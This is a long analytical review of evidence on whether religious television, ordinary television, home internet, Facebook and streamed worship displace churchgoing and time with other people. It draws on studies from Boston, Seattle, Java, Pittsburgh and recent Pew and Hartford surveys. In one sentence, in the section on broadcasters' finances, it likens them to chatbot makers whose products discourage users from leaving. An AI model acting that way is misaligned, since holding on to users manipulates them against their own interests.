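In 1981 Horsfield tested five broadcasters by asking them about conversion. Over the next nine months they sent him 54 mailings. Six answered his enquiry, and most of the others were mainly requests for money. The mailings barely suggested that he join a church, and none of the broadcasters passed his name to one. The mail was still arriving when he wrote the preface to *Religious Television* (1984).

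In 1980 Hilton studied the content of 15 programmes whose makers bought their airtime, and found that none of them mentioned the local church. Even Robert Schuller's programme didn't, though he had a reputation for urging viewers to go to church locally.

These studies are small. One person's enquiry may have been lost, and a preacher who often recommended churchgoing could have left it out of the broadcast that Hilton watched. But their findings agree with the Boston records, and they cover what happened before and after a viewer responded. Someone could apparently watch a programme, decide to become a Christian, and read the broadcaster's letters for most of a year with little encouragement to go to church.

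### Campaigns that worked with churches

Other evangelists involved the churches from the start. Billy Graham preached at large meetings called crusades, including one in the Seattle area in May 1976. Months beforehand, pastors appointed members of their congregations to lead the preparations. At the meetings, 18,136 people made a public religious decision. The organisers called them inquirers, and the usual practice was to send each inquirer's details to a participating church nearby.

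Win Arn, a Baptist researcher, studied the results a year later. Time's *What is the "bottom line"?* described him as a Graham admirer. According to Horsfield, 30.6% of the inquirers had come forward for conversion. Only 11.2% of those who made a decision joined one of the crusade's follow-up groups, and 8% finished the course.

Arn's magazine found similar results in Indianapolis and Fresno, where local churches had run the "Here's Life, America" campaign, which combined advertising with personal telephone calls. Of 1,665 people who decided to accept Christ, 242 (14.5%) started a Bible study group and 101 (6%) completed it. At least 85% of respondents in each campaign never joined a follow-up group, even though churches were involved throughout. This figure somewhat overstates the failure, since people who already belonged to a church may have seen no need for a new group.

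The number of people who joined a church because of the Seattle crusade is disputed. Arn relied on ministers' estimates, which came to 1,285 new members. Horsfield gives the success rate as 7%, while Arn gives 15.3% in a Christianity Today interview, *“Church Growth” Leader Win Arn Responds to Firebaugh’s Conclusions*. Both percentages probably describe the same 1,285 people, who make up 7.1% of all the inquirers. Arn says that over half of the inquirers came forward to renew an existing faith, and the 1,285 make up 15.3% of the other 8,400 or so.

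Graham's organisation then commissioned its own survey, which began in the autumn of 1979. Firebaugh, in *How Effective Are City Wide Crusades*, reports that most of the inquirers who replied were already church members, but that 16% said they were now members because of the crusade. If the same share held for all 18,136 inquirers, there would be about 2,900 new members. Firebaugh adds that even if nobody who ignored the questionnaire had joined a church, the total would still exceed Arn's by at least 450.

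But this calculation leaves out the inquirers whom the survey never reached. The organisation selected about 500, located 314 and received 189 replies, so the 16% amounts to about 30 people. They are 6% of the original 500, which implies about 1,100 new members, slightly fewer than Arn counted. That estimate is too low, because some of the missing people had surely joined churches where they had moved, but the survey still cannot rule out Arn's figure.

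The churches' own follow-up was also patchy. Among the ministers and lay leaders who answered Firebaugh's survey, 90% thought following up inquirers was mainly the local church's job. Yet only one minister in three said his church had been involved or very involved in it, and 42% said it had not been involved at all, so a referral did not guarantee that a pastor would call. Arn complained that crusades usually assigned people to churches by address, with little thought to whether they would fit in. Bruce Cook, who coordinated a media campaign in Atlanta, said in Christianity Today's *Agape Atlanta* that without active churches there would have been "no one to follow up" the people who responded.

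### A friend in the pew

Knowing someone in the congregation may have mattered more than a referral. Of the Seattle converts who were active in a church a year later, 82.8% had a friend or relative in that congregation. But Arn did not report how many of the people who never joined also had friends in a nearby church. If most of them did, having a friend there made little difference.

George Thompson asked people what had brought them to church. In 1974 the Christian and Missionary Alliance, a small denomination, was founding two congregations in Tallahassee, Florida. It advertised by post, on highway signs, in the newspaper, and on radio and television, and sent people door to door. Thompson questioned 192 people who had attended and filled in a visitor's card, and 251 people chosen from the telephone book.

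By the end of the 18-month project, 40% of the general public and 82% of the attenders had heard of the denomination. Direct mail was by far the most common source, and only 5% named the television advertisements. When Thompson asked the attenders why they had come, 86% said someone had invited them personally, 8% mentioned the newspaper advertisements, and nobody mentioned television. He concluded that mass media can inform people about a church but that getting them to attend takes personal contact.

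The Tallahassee campaign was a weak test of television, however. The denomination ran fifteen 30-second advertisements, seven and a half minutes in all. Seeing them is quite different from watching the same preacher every week for years. People may also credit the neighbour who invited them and forget the advertisement that made the name familiar.

James Engel surveyed people who had phoned Channel 38, a Chicago television station, to accept Christ, and 33.86% said they had gone to church more since the call. Horsfield thinks that many of them had moved from occasional to regular attendance, so the station was probably reviving old ties to a church more often than creating new ones. Reviving old ties would still be complementarity if the call caused it. But people often make such calls during a crisis, when they might return to church anyway, and Engel had no comparison group.

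### Reasons to keep the viewer

Broadcasters had a financial motive to hold on to the people who responded. Viewers supplied 98% of the *PTL Club*'s income in 1979 and 83% of the income of Falwell's programme. Horsfield argues that this dependence encouraged preachers to present their programmes as enough on their own.

Hoover shows that when someone phoned CBN's *The 700 Club* for prayer, the network added the caller to its mailing list and later asked for a membership fee of $20 a month. Callers who agreed paid $240 a year, and some went on to give far more, since about half of the programme's income came from the top 5% of donors. Professional staff phoned these donors to thank them or pray with them. The counselling line was also CBN's main way of finding new supporters, which gave the network a conflict of interest. Companies that make chatbots that discourage users from leaving have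 a similar one.

But the financial motive cannot fully explain this. Graham's organisation received 80% of its income from contributions in 1978, and it still worked closely with churches. One difference is that Graham relied on local congregations to prepare for his meetings, whereas a television preacher could reach viewers without help from their pastors. CBN would also not necessarily have lost a donor by sending a caller to church, since most of its partners had a church and supported both. It may have neglected referrals simply because they took time and brought in no money.

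Recommending a church was also awkward for a programme with viewers from many denominations. Hoover found that CBN carefully trained its counsellors to avoid laying down doctrine, and it is hard to suggest a particular congregation without taking sides. Programmes for outsiders also depended on believers for money, and believers who already had a church did not need a preacher to recommend one. The trade magazine Religious Broadcasting (1993) described a "dual challenge" for ministries that had to win the support of believers while speaking the language of everyone else.

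### Viewers' own accounts

Hoover also interviewed twenty members of *The 700 Club*, or couples and families of members, in the Philadelphia area, and worked out the order in which their faith, viewing and churchgoing had developed. Nearly all had been religious long before they started watching. Many had turned to the programme after a death, illness or other disaster, and they generally used it alongside their churches.

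In twenty interviews, only one man described his active faith as beginning with *The 700 Club*. He had grown up Catholic and drifted away. He came across the programme during a prayer of repentance, found himself saying it too, and began to weep. He phoned a CBN counsellor to ask what had happened to him, and she told him he had been born again. After some time looking for a way to practise his faith, he began attending an evangelical church. This was the path broadcasters hoped viewers would take.

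The broadcaster seldom sent people to congregations, but several others came into contact with people outside any congregation through the programme. One woman began watching around the time of her son's suicide and later volunteered at CBN's local counselling centre. A retired minister visited the network's headquarters in Virginia, where strangers hugged him and talked about Jesus, and he called it "a taste of heaven". Hoover places *The 700 Club* in what he calls the "para-church", a loose network of missions, publishers, prison ministries and similar groups that let people practise their religion outside a church.

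Hoover found his interviewees on the programme's membership list, so their relationship with it had lasted. Someone who phoned once in distress, received a few appeals for money and lost interest would not have been on the list. No one seems to have traced such callers, who would be the best evidence of what people lost by not getting a referral.

### Would referral have helped?

Comparing CBN's 3% with the 7% or 15% from Seattle can't show whether working with churches made the difference, because CBN's figure counts referrals per call and Arn's counts people who had become church members a year later. Many inquirers had also come to the crusade because someone invited them, while a viewer who phoned CBN may have been alone in the house. The records are good evidence that broadcasters rarely directed people to churches, but they can't show how many more people would have joined if the broadcasters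 had done so.

The Boston centre could have tested whether a call from a pastor led more converts to attend a new church. It could have chosen half of its 2,724 converts at random and asked a local pastor to ring each of them, while giving the other 1,362 the usual service. If 10% of those receiving the usual service were attending a new church a year later, the trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13.5% among those assigned a pastor's call, provided CBN could still reach everyone. What happened in Seattle gives some reason to expect little from passing on a name and address. An introduction to one member who promised to save the caller a seat might have done better, and CBN could have tested that in the same way.

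## Television, home internet and Facebook: effects on time with other people

No religious broadcaster seems to have run such a trial, but researchers later studied ordinary television, the home internet and Facebook using stronger designs than those of the religious surveys. They also measured a wider range of contact with other people, whereas the religious surveys had mainly covered church.

The Annenberg team had blamed general television for keeping people out of church. Robert Putnam argued more broadly in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television was a major reason Americans had been dropping out of clubs, committees and other organised groups for decades. He guessed that television and other electronic entertainment explained about a quarter of the decline. People who watched a lot of television did belong to fewer groups, but they may have watched so much because they had nowhere to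 go in the evening.

Olken (2009) notes in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that Putnam acknowledged how little causal evidence there was about television's effects and relied on a single study for it. That study followed three isolated Canadian towns in the 1970s, one of which was getting television for the first time. People in that town took less part in community activities after television arrived, but with only three towns it is hard to rule out some other local change as the cause.

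### Mountains in Java

The economist Benjamin Olken used a natural experiment to compare hundreds of places in rural East and Central Java, Indonesia, where terrain largely determined who got more television channels. The countryside is densely populated and mountainous, and the transmitters mainly serve the large cities. A village with a clear line of sight to a city therefore receives more channels than a nearby village behind a mountain.

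Olken surveyed just over 600 villages in 2003 and 2004. Interviewers asked the head of each hamlet to list every group that met there, and asked people in a sample of households which groups they had attended in the past three months. The villages had many groups, 179 on average, or one for every 15 adults. People watched about two hours of television and listened to an hour of radio a day.

Olken compared villages only with others in the same district and adjusted for their elevation and distance from towns. To check whether villages with good reception had been different to begin with, he used a 1990 census, taken before private television reached the area, that recorded which villages had sports, arts, youth and welfare groups. After dropping the two of 155 subdistricts with the most extreme reception, he found no significant relationship between reception and these earlier groups or the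 other village characteristics he tested.

For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about seven more minutes a day watching television and about seven more listening to radio. Radio and television signals tend to be strong in the same places, so Olken could not separate their effects. Each extra channel was also associated with about 7% fewer groups in the village, or around 12 fewer in an average village. Hamlet heads reported 11% lower attendance at meetings per adult, and villagers reported taking part in about 4% fewer types of group. Because Olken counted the groups in whole villages, his figures include losses to people who never watched.

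The extra television and radio time was much longer than the meeting time people gave up. With one more channel in the village, an adult watched or listened for 14 more minutes a day, or about 21 hours over three months, and attended roughly one fewer meeting in that period. Even if the meeting lasted three hours, most of the 21 hours must have replaced other activities or overlapped with them, as when people listen to the radio while they work.

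So a shortage of time probably does not explain the whole decline. Olken suspected this because trust was lower too. On average 25% of villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and each extra channel lowered this by 3.6 percentage points. The programmes themselves could have made viewers more suspicious, and people who trust their neighbours less may be less willing to join a group with them. But trust may also have fallen because people met less often.

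Olken also asked about social visits in the past week, to check whether villagers had swapped formal meetings for evenings around a neighbour's television and so lost little company. Visits seemed to fall as well, although the result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The decline was strongest for visits to and from households without a television. He suggests that television owners increasingly preferred staying in to visiting neighbours who did not have one.

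### Prayer groups, savings clubs and roads

Television caused the largest decline in groups tied to village government, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and the volunteer crews that maintain paths and other shared property. Savings clubs, in which members pay into a pot at each meeting and take turns receiving it, fell by 14% for each extra channel. Television can't mend a path or lend anyone money, so meeting the same needs can't be how it shrank these groups. Health and women's groups seemed unaffected.

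Religious groups, most of them for studying the Koran, seem to have lost less attendance than other groups, and may have lost none. They made up only a fifth of all groups but two-fifths of attendance, because they met so often. Each extra channel was associated with a 17% fall in attendance at non-religious groups and a 2% rise at religious ones, though the data for religious groups are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 12%.

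Olken's second test complicates this. Until 1993 Indonesia outside the capital had essentially one free television station, run by the government, and a decade later it had as many as 11. Using national surveys from 1991 and 2003, Olken found that participation fell more in places that gained more channels. Each extra channel lowered the share of people who took part in any of six kinds of group by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. Participation in religious groups fell by 1.7 points.

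This test has the advantage of following the same places over time, but its measure of reception was cruder. Village heads reported only whether each station could reach the village, while the Java interviewers had asked whether the picture was clear enough to watch. When Olken tried the cruder measure on his Java villages, it predicted neither how much people watched nor how many groups there were. When he estimated the national effect using only the differences in reception caused by mountains, the estimated fall in participation grew from 2.4 points to 8. Both estimates show a fall, but they differ so much that the size of the national effect is quite uncertain. The Java survey is better evidence, but its results for religious groups are inconclusive.

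Putnam had also argued, in earlier work on Italy, that places with a weaker civic life are governed worse. Olken could test this because every village in his Java survey was building a road with public money. Anyone could attend the meetings where the builders planned the road and accounted for the spending. Each extra television channel a village could receive reduced attendance by about 3%. But just as many people spoke at the meetings, and they were as likely to raise a problem that involved corruption.

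Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. On average, the villages had claimed about a quarter more than the engineers' estimate. This gap was no larger where reception was better, and in most of Olken's comparisons it was slightly smaller. This may be because the people who stopped coming to the meetings were mainly officials and other local leaders, while ordinary villagers came about as often.

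In Java, participation in meetings fell, but theft did not increase. A finding that a new medium reduces participation therefore does not establish that the expected harm followed, unless the researchers also measured that harm.

Television was already familiar to these villagers. Seven in ten households owned a set, and the extra channels led existing viewers to watch more. The losses were still present about ten years after private television arrived. The early negative results for home internet did not last nearly as long.

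### The Pittsburgh families

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave 93 Pittsburgh families computers and internet access in a project called HomeNet. They recruited the families through high school journalism programmes and community development organisations, surveyed them beforehand, and used software to record how long each person spent online.

*Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households after one to two years online. Those who used the internet more had come to talk less with their families, keep up with fewer people, and feel lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because the families used the internet mainly to communicate, which is usually good for people.

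The findings made national news, under headlines such as "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". An article from Harvard's Belfer Center described a scenario in which worried parents decide to get rid of the family's internet connection, and said the results could devastate the industry if people accepted them as fact. But the changes were small. The average local social circle shrank from 24 people to 23.

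The researchers surveyed the families again in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) compares the two sets of results. The table shows what was associated with heavier internet use.

| Measure | First 12–18 months (169 people) | Two to three years (208 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
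| Talking with family | Fell | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |

Only the rise in stress lasted. The team was not sure why, but guessed that people had more messages to get through, or found the more complicated things they did online frustrating (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001). Robert Kraut told reporters that for some the internet was "just another thing on their to-do list".

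### A second sample, and a trial that fell apart

The first project had no comparison group without the internet. It compared heavy internet users with light users, adjusting for how sociable or lonely each person had been before. Some other change in a person's life could still have affected both internet use and social contact.

In 1998 the team tried to fix this with a randomised trial. They recruited people around Pittsburgh who had recently bought a computer or a television, and offered free internet service to half of the households with a new computer. The other half received $225 instead. Within six months 84% of the households given money had arranged their own internet access, while 94% of those offered free service were online. With so little difference between the groups, the researchers abandoned the comparison and went back to comparing heavier users with lighter ones. Researchers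 have to run this kind of trial while most people are still willing to delay getting the technology.

The new sample had 446 people according to the chapter by Kiesler and colleagues, but 406 according to the abstract of the journal article, *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002). Participants reported their own internet use, which is less reliable than logging it by computer. For those whose use the researchers could also log, the two measures agreed only moderately.

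In this sample, people who used the internet more saw their contact with others grow over the year. For each standard deviation of extra use, their local social circle grew by 0.12 standard deviations, their distant one by 0.15, and their face-to-face time with friends and family by 0.09. They also became slightly more trusting. But heavier users came to know a little less about the Pittsburgh area and were less keen to go on living there. The internet may have weakened their attachment to the place while helping them keep up with people.

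Across the whole sample, watching television was the only home activity that declined as people got internet access. If the hours online came out of television, that would help explain why people did not spend less time with others. It would also mean that a new medium's effect depends partly on what it replaces. An hour of email might leave someone with more contact if it replaced an hour of television, but not if it replaced dinner with the family.

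The effects also varied with personality. The researchers had two competing hypotheses. The "social compensation" hypothesis was that shy or isolated people would gain most, because they could find online the company they lacked at home. The "rich get richer" hypothesis was that outgoing people with plenty of support would gain most, because they would use the internet to see more of the people they knew.

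The results supported the "rich get richer" hypothesis. Outgoing people who used the internet more became less lonely and more involved in their communities, and their self-esteem rose. Among introverts, heavier use was associated with more loneliness and lower self-esteem.

*Internet Paradox Revisited* draws the same conclusion about social support, but on weaker evidence. Kiesler and colleagues found only two significant differences. With heavier use, people with more support talked more with their families and gained more computer skill than those with less. They may have gained more skill simply because they had more people to ask for help.

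### Why did the losses disappear?

Jackson, von Eye and colleagues (2004), in an article about internet use among poorer families, suggest that the early harm may have faded because the participants gained experience and changed how they used the internet. A beginner in 1995, for example, might have spent whole evenings talking to strangers in chat rooms, but by 1998 might have been writing to a sister instead.

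Another explanation is that the families' friends and relatives came online. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. Few of the friends and relatives had it when the study began, so time online was often time away from the people the families knew. Three years later, many had email too. By then the internet also offered more, including instant messaging and better local information.

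Kiesler and colleagues think the changes in the internet mattered most. Their reason is that the original families and the new sample had similar results in 1998, though they were quite different groups. If learning were the whole explanation, people who had just bought a computer should have had the same difficult period as the original families. But the original families included more computer novices, so the new sample may have had less to learn. A clearer test would have compared complete beginners in 1998 with beginners in 1995.

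The original result may also have been unreliable. Critics objected to the measures of well-being and to the sample, which was small and came largely from families with unusually strong social ties. People with unusually large social circles have more contacts to lose, and some will probably report smaller circles when surveyed again, whether or not they have a computer at home. This would explain a general decline, but it would explain a link between the decline and heavier internet use only if the most sociable people also went online the most.

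The follow-up data support the view that the result was fragile for some outcomes but not for others. For loneliness and depression, the effect of heavier use differed significantly between the early and late periods. Kiesler and colleagues report no such difference for social circles or talking with family. They found only that heavier use had no clear effect on contact over the whole period, in a somewhat different set of people. So there is fair evidence that early internet use made these people lonelier for a while, but poor evidence that it ever much reduced their contact with other people.

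Other researchers answered the 1998 paper with experiments. *In Defense of the Internet* (2002) reports that people became less lonely over five online chats with an anonymous partner. But the researchers gave participants someone to talk to, which home internet access alone does not do.

Which explanation is right matters because people often cite the Pittsburgh reversal as a reason not to worry about the next technology. If the families learned better habits, users of companion chatbots might do the same. If the internet instead stopped making people lonely because their friends joined it, the reversal is less reassuring. Unlike email, a chatbot does not become more useful for keeping in touch with friends when they use one too.

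An alarming early result about a new medium may therefore accurately describe its first users in its first years and still be a poor forecast. The positive results of 1998 and 1999 may also be a poor forecast, because they came from one year in one city and from people whose favourite online activity was writing to people they already knew. Kraut and his colleagues wrote in 2001 that research had "not yet led to consensus" on how the internet affected social involvement.

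### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. About 61% named a price below $102. The economists paid a random subset of this group to deactivate, and the rest kept using Facebook as the comparison group.

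Allcott and colleagues found that giving up Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average participant. Participants' other online activity also fell. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends.

This is good evidence that Facebook had displaced some time with other people, because the people who gave it up were chosen at random. It is also evidence that some of the time on Facebook had replaced watching television alone, rather than time with others. An hour less of Facebook clearly did not mean an hour more with friends, just as 21 more hours of television and radio in Java were associated with only about one missed meeting.

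People who deactivated their Facebook accounts reported being somewhat happier, more satisfied with life, and less anxious and depressed. Overall well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is very small for any one person but could add up to a lot across hundreds of millions of users. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

The trial took place in the month before an election, so some of the relief people felt on leaving Facebook may have come from missing the political arguments. It also left out the 39% of recruits who wanted $102 or more to leave for the month, just as the later ChatGPT trial left out people who wanted more than its weekly payment. The excluded Facebook users may have been the people whose social lives depended on it most, who could have lost a great deal from a month away, or the people it kept at home most, who could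 have gained more than average.

After the four weeks, people who had deactivated wanted less money to do it again than they otherwise would have. Several weeks later, they were still using Facebook over a fifth less. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it. If so, that is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether a medium has harmed or helped their social lives, as the surveys of religious viewers did, because people may not know until they have tried living without it. But a month away also breaks the habit of opening Facebook, so people may use it less without having learned anything about its value.

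By contrast, *Social Media Use, Social Displacement, and Well-Being*, a 2022 review by Jeffrey Hall and Dong Liu, found little support for the idea that time on social media comes out of face-to-face time with close friends and family. Studies may seem to disagree partly because they make different kinds of comparison. Sociable people have more reason to use social media, since they have more friends to follow and more parties to arrange. In an ordinary survey, this would hide a modest drop in users' time with other people, much as devoutness hid the drop in churchgoing in the invented town.

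The trial does not show whether the effect lasts, though, because it also measured only an early result, at four weeks. In the first month without Facebook, people may call friends they have been meaning to see, but by the sixth month they may be spending their evenings as before, on a different app. The Pittsburgh families' loneliness faded after a year or two, and the extra time people spent with others after leaving Facebook could fade as well.

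The people who deactivated also left a network that all their friends were still using. If the neighbours organise a barbecue on Facebook, someone who has deactivated may not hear about it. In a town where nobody had Facebook, a neighbour would have invited them in person. The trial could therefore understate how much Facebook had reduced the time people spent together. Olken's study did not have this problem, because mountains had blocked the signal for everyone in a village.

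## Online religion and streamed worship

Churches went online at about the same time as the Pittsburgh families. At the end of 1999, the sociologist Christopher Helland looked through religious websites and drew a distinction that researchers still use. Most sites offered *religion online*, which is information from an institution, such as its teachings or service times. A few offered *online religion*, where visitors could pray together, argue about their beliefs or join a ceremony. Official churches mostly published information, and unofficial groups ran most of the sites where people could take part.

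The distinction between offering religious information online and letting people participate soon became less clear. As Helland explains in *Online Religion as Lived Religion* (2005), churches began to add features such as prayer-request forms, and Glenn Young argued that information and participation were two ends of a range. Helland accepted this but thought it still mattered who could speak to whom. A church that emails a daily prayer to subscribers communicates one-to-many, much as a broadcaster does, while a chat room is many-to-many because everyone in it can address everyone else.

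Helland compared two rituals. In 1997 a priest who called himself Father John Missing began holding a ceremony in a chat room every Tuesday at ten in the evening, where people typed prayers and blessings to one another. The Church of the Simple Faith had a web page for "e-Communion". The visitor fetched bread and a cup of juice, set aside 15 to 20 minutes, and clicked alone through the readings and song lyrics. Helland counted only the chat room as online religion. No record of what people typed there has survived, so he was judging it by its announced programme.

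Online religion could displace more churchgoing than religion online does, because it supplies some of the company that people go to church for. But someone who gives up a prayer meeting to type prayers with other people still has human contact, though of a different kind, while someone who takes e-Communion instead of going to church loses that contact altogether. A chatbot, like an interactive web page, can respond to everything a person does and still leave them without human company.

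### Email congregations

In her doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *An Investigation of the Nature of the Church*, Heidi Campbell (2001) studied three Christian groups that met by email. One was for people interested in prophecy, one was for evangelicals with impaired sight or other sensory disabilities, and one was for Anglicans. She read and joined in their discussions, sent the members questionnaires and then interviewed some of them in person.

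Critics at the time feared that people would leave their churches for online groups. Campbell found that most members of the email group were active in a local church, and many were lay readers or Sunday school teachers. They described the group as a supplement to church. It mainly gave them friendship, even if they had joined to get information. One Anglican said she could not share communion with the other members, "and I can only very rarely hug them".

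A few members did use their group in place of a church. Some told Campbell they could not find a church that would accept them, others that they could not find one with the teaching they wanted, and others that they were not ready to return after bad experiences in a church. A disabled woman in the evangelical group said that having no regular church was a great sadness and that the group would never replace one. Like the dissatisfied viewers of the electronic church, these people seem to have lost their congregations before they found a substitute.

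Some of the churchgoers' comments are less reassuring. One Anglican knew more about many people on the email list than about members of the parish. Another found little honesty or trust in the local congregation and said that searching for community online partly made up for it. People who confide in an email list may put less effort into getting to know others at their church. They could do this for years without missing a service, so attendance figures would not show it.

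The groups also led to new meetings in person. Members of the Anglican list gathered in Toronto for a weekend that included a Mass, in which twelve of them took lay or pastoral roles. Such meetings were fairly common elsewhere too. In Rota and Krüger's *The Dynamics of Religion, Media, and Community* (2019), Anna Neumaier reports on her survey of 450 users of German-language Christian discussion boards, 27% of whom had met other users face to face at least occasionally. Of the survey's statements about community, respondents agreed least with the one that they felt better understood online than offline.

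Campbell and Neumaier both studied people who had chosen to join a group and write to strangers about their faith. Such people are probably more sociable about religion than most churchgoers, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary congregation moves online, as nearly all did in 2020.

### The forced test

Before the pandemic, 45% of American congregations had some form of online worship, and only about half of those streamed services regularly, according to *This Place Means Everything to Me* (Exploring the Pandemic Impact on Congregations, 2025), a report from the Hartford Institute for Religion Research. The Polis Center (2022) reports that in an earlier Hartford survey, 88% of churches had suspended in-person worship for some time. The share offering online worship quickly reached 85%. Most churches kept streaming after they reopened, and 75% still offered online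 worship in 2023.

The pandemic closures led people who would never have chosen streamed worship to try it. Pew Research Center's *Online Religious Services Appeal to Many Americans* (2023) reports that in July 2020 a third of American adults had watched a religious service in the past month, and that a little more than half of these had done so for the first time during the pandemic. When the buildings reopened, these people could go back or keep watching from home. If a stream is an adequate substitute for church, we would expect many of them to have stayed home.

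The pandemic was a seriously flawed experiment in streamed worship because almost every church closed and began streaming in the same few weeks. People who stopped attending might have come to prefer the stream, but they might also have been afraid of infection or lost the habit of going. Hardly any churches closed without streaming, so there was little to show what the closures did on their own.

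A recovery in church attendance is easier to interpret than a decline would have been, because fear and broken habits could also have caused a decline. If people came back despite both, streaming can't have done much to keep them away.

### Where attendance stands

Hartford surveyed the leaders of 7,453 congregations in late 2025. Religion News Service's *Worship attendance at churches up for the first time in decades* (2026) gives the results together with those of earlier surveys.

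| When | Median attendance in person |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 137 |
| 2020, before the pandemic | 65 |
| During the pandemic | 45 |
| 2025 | 70 |

The median congregation lost more than half its people between 2000 and 2020, when few churches streamed regularly, so streaming cannot explain most of the decline. At that rate, about 3.7% a year, it would have shrunk to about 54 people by 2025 even without a pandemic. Instead it grew to 70 while most churches offered a stream. That growth would have been unlikely if streaming had drawn away a third or a half of in-person attenders.

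A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. Perhaps the median church has 70 people with its stream but would have had 75 without it, a loss of one person in fifteen. No survey of attendance could detect that loss, because nobody knows what attendance would have been without streaming. Other changes, such as new members or a renewed interest in religion, may have offset it.

The median can also rise when nobody new comes to church. Suppose a town has five churches, with 20, 40, 65, 100 and 300 people, so the median is 65. If the smallest closes and its members stay home, the median rises to 82.5, although the town has lost 20 churchgoers. Something like this may have happened nationally, since small congregations were more likely to be shrinking than large ones. In the 2025 survey, 43% of congregations said they had grown by at least 5% and 46% said they had shrunk by at least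 5%. Hartford's researchers said they had not found a revival.

Surveys of individuals avoid this problem because they include people who no longer go to any church. Pew Research Center's *How the Pandemic Has Affected Attendance at U.S. Religious Services* (2023) found that one in five Americans reported going in person less often than before the pandemic. But the vast majority of people Pew surveyed in both 2019 and 2022 described their attendance in roughly the same way each time. Some of those who reported going less often may have exaggerated the change in hindsight. Others may have cut down a little, from every Sunday to most Sundays, and given the same answer as before. Overall, in-person attendance was slightly lower than in 2019.

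### Who watches, and who only watches

Pew Research Center's largest recent survey of religion, in 2023 and 2024, asked separately about attending services in person and watching them online or on television. *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) reports that 16% of U.S. adults do both at least monthly, 17% only attend in person and 8% only watch. About 60% do neither that often.

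About 70% of people who watch streamed services monthly also attend in person every month, compared with about 22% of everyone else. As with religious television, the most likely reason is that devout people do more of both. The figures would look much the same whether streams encouraged attendance or reduced it.

The 8% who only watch give a rough upper limit on how many people have replaced church entirely. If all of them would otherwise attend every month, monthly attendance would be 41% instead of 33%, and churches would have lost about a fifth of their regular attenders to screens. The true figure must be well below that, because some of these viewers are too ill to go out and some never went to church. In Pew's 2022 survey, two-thirds of regular viewers had started watching before the pandemic, though the survey missed anyone who started in 2020 and had already stopped.

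But the 8% leaves out people who have only partly replaced church. Someone who used to go every Sunday, and now goes twice a month and watches from home on the other Sundays, is among the 16% who do both. She still counts as a monthly attender, although she sees her congregation half as often.

The 2024 Hartford survey of 24,165 churchgoers found that about three-quarters worshipped only or mainly in person, 19% mixed in-person and online worship, and 7% were mainly or entirely online. Those who mixed formats were more likely than the online group to have increased their attendance over five years. Many of them had children at home, and Hartford's researchers suggest that they would once have skipped church on a difficult morning and now watch instead. If so, some of their extra attendance took place at home and only supplements in-person worship.

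Overall, 21% of the churchgoers had increased their attendance and 15% had reduced it. Like Hilton's survey of one Presbyterian congregation, this survey could not include people who had left. About half the answers came through churches, which passed the questionnaire to everyone connected with them. The rest came from commercial survey panels that admitted only people who attended at least a few times a year.

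The most common reason for watching online was convenience, which 46% of online worshippers mentioned, while only 8% said they preferred the online experience. This looks like Horsfield's satisficing, since the stream was good enough and took less effort than going in person. However, about three in ten cited illness, caring for someone, or difficulty getting around, and without the stream many of them would probably have had no service at all.

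Catholic and Orthodox churchgoers were much more likely to attend in person. Hartford's researchers attribute this to the central place of communion, the same reason Gaddy and Pritchard gave for their results on religious television. Seeing the pattern again in a different medium makes the explanation more convincing.

### Watching someone else's church

Televised preachers usually had no connection with the viewer's own church, but a streamed service can come from the viewer's own congregation, which might help keep the viewer attached to it. In Pew's 2022 survey, however, only 26% of regular viewers watched services solely from the church they attended in person. Another 38% also watched other congregations, and 36% had no congregation that they attended in person.

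In the Hartford survey, 46% of churchgoers regularly took part in services at a congregation other than their main one, whether in person, online or on television. They attended, gave and volunteered at their main church as much as other churchgoers did. The lead researcher, Scott Thumma, told Religion News Service that this "did not detract from one's commitment to one's home church". He may be right, but people who take part in two churches are presumably keener than average, and they might have done even more at their main church without the second. The 7% who said they had more than one church home were less committed to the church that surveyed them.

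Streaming may also attract new members. Among churchgoers who had joined their congregation within the past five years, 15% said the chance to take part online was an important attraction. Far more mentioned the church's beliefs and values (63%) or a welcoming atmosphere (45%). About seven in ten of these newcomers had come from another church, so some of the gain for one congregation was a loss for another, as Horsfield suspected of television.

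The median congregation's income rose from $120,000 in 2020 to $205,000 in 2025, much faster than prices, and about 40% of it now comes in online. Thumma thinks online giving explains much of the increase, since people no longer have to be present, or even remember, to give. This helps the church's budget, but a treasurer can no longer tell from the collection whether people are attending.

### Did people who streamed fail to return?

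Philippa Martyr studied this directly in Australia, where Catholic churches closed in March 2020 and most reopened from June. For *Factors Affecting Australian Catholics' Return to Mass After COVID-19 Church Closures* (2022), she surveyed 806 Catholics who could attend again by October 2020. She asked how often they had gone to Mass before and after the closures, and which of thirteen kinds of online or televised worship they had used in between. She also asked about twelve ways of worshipping in person that had remained possible for some, such as praying in another person's home or attending a private Mass.

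How often people had attended before was the best predictor of their return to in-person worship. Those who had found ways to worship in person during the closures also returned more, with a standardised effect of 0.20. Online worship had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

This null result is more informative than most because the estimate was fairly precise. Martyr scored attendance from 0 (never) to 4 (Sundays and some weekdays). Each additional kind of online worship was associated with a change of between −0.01 and +0.07 points. Even at the bottom of that range, someone who had used five more kinds of online worship than another person would have scored only 0.05 points lower after the churches reopened.

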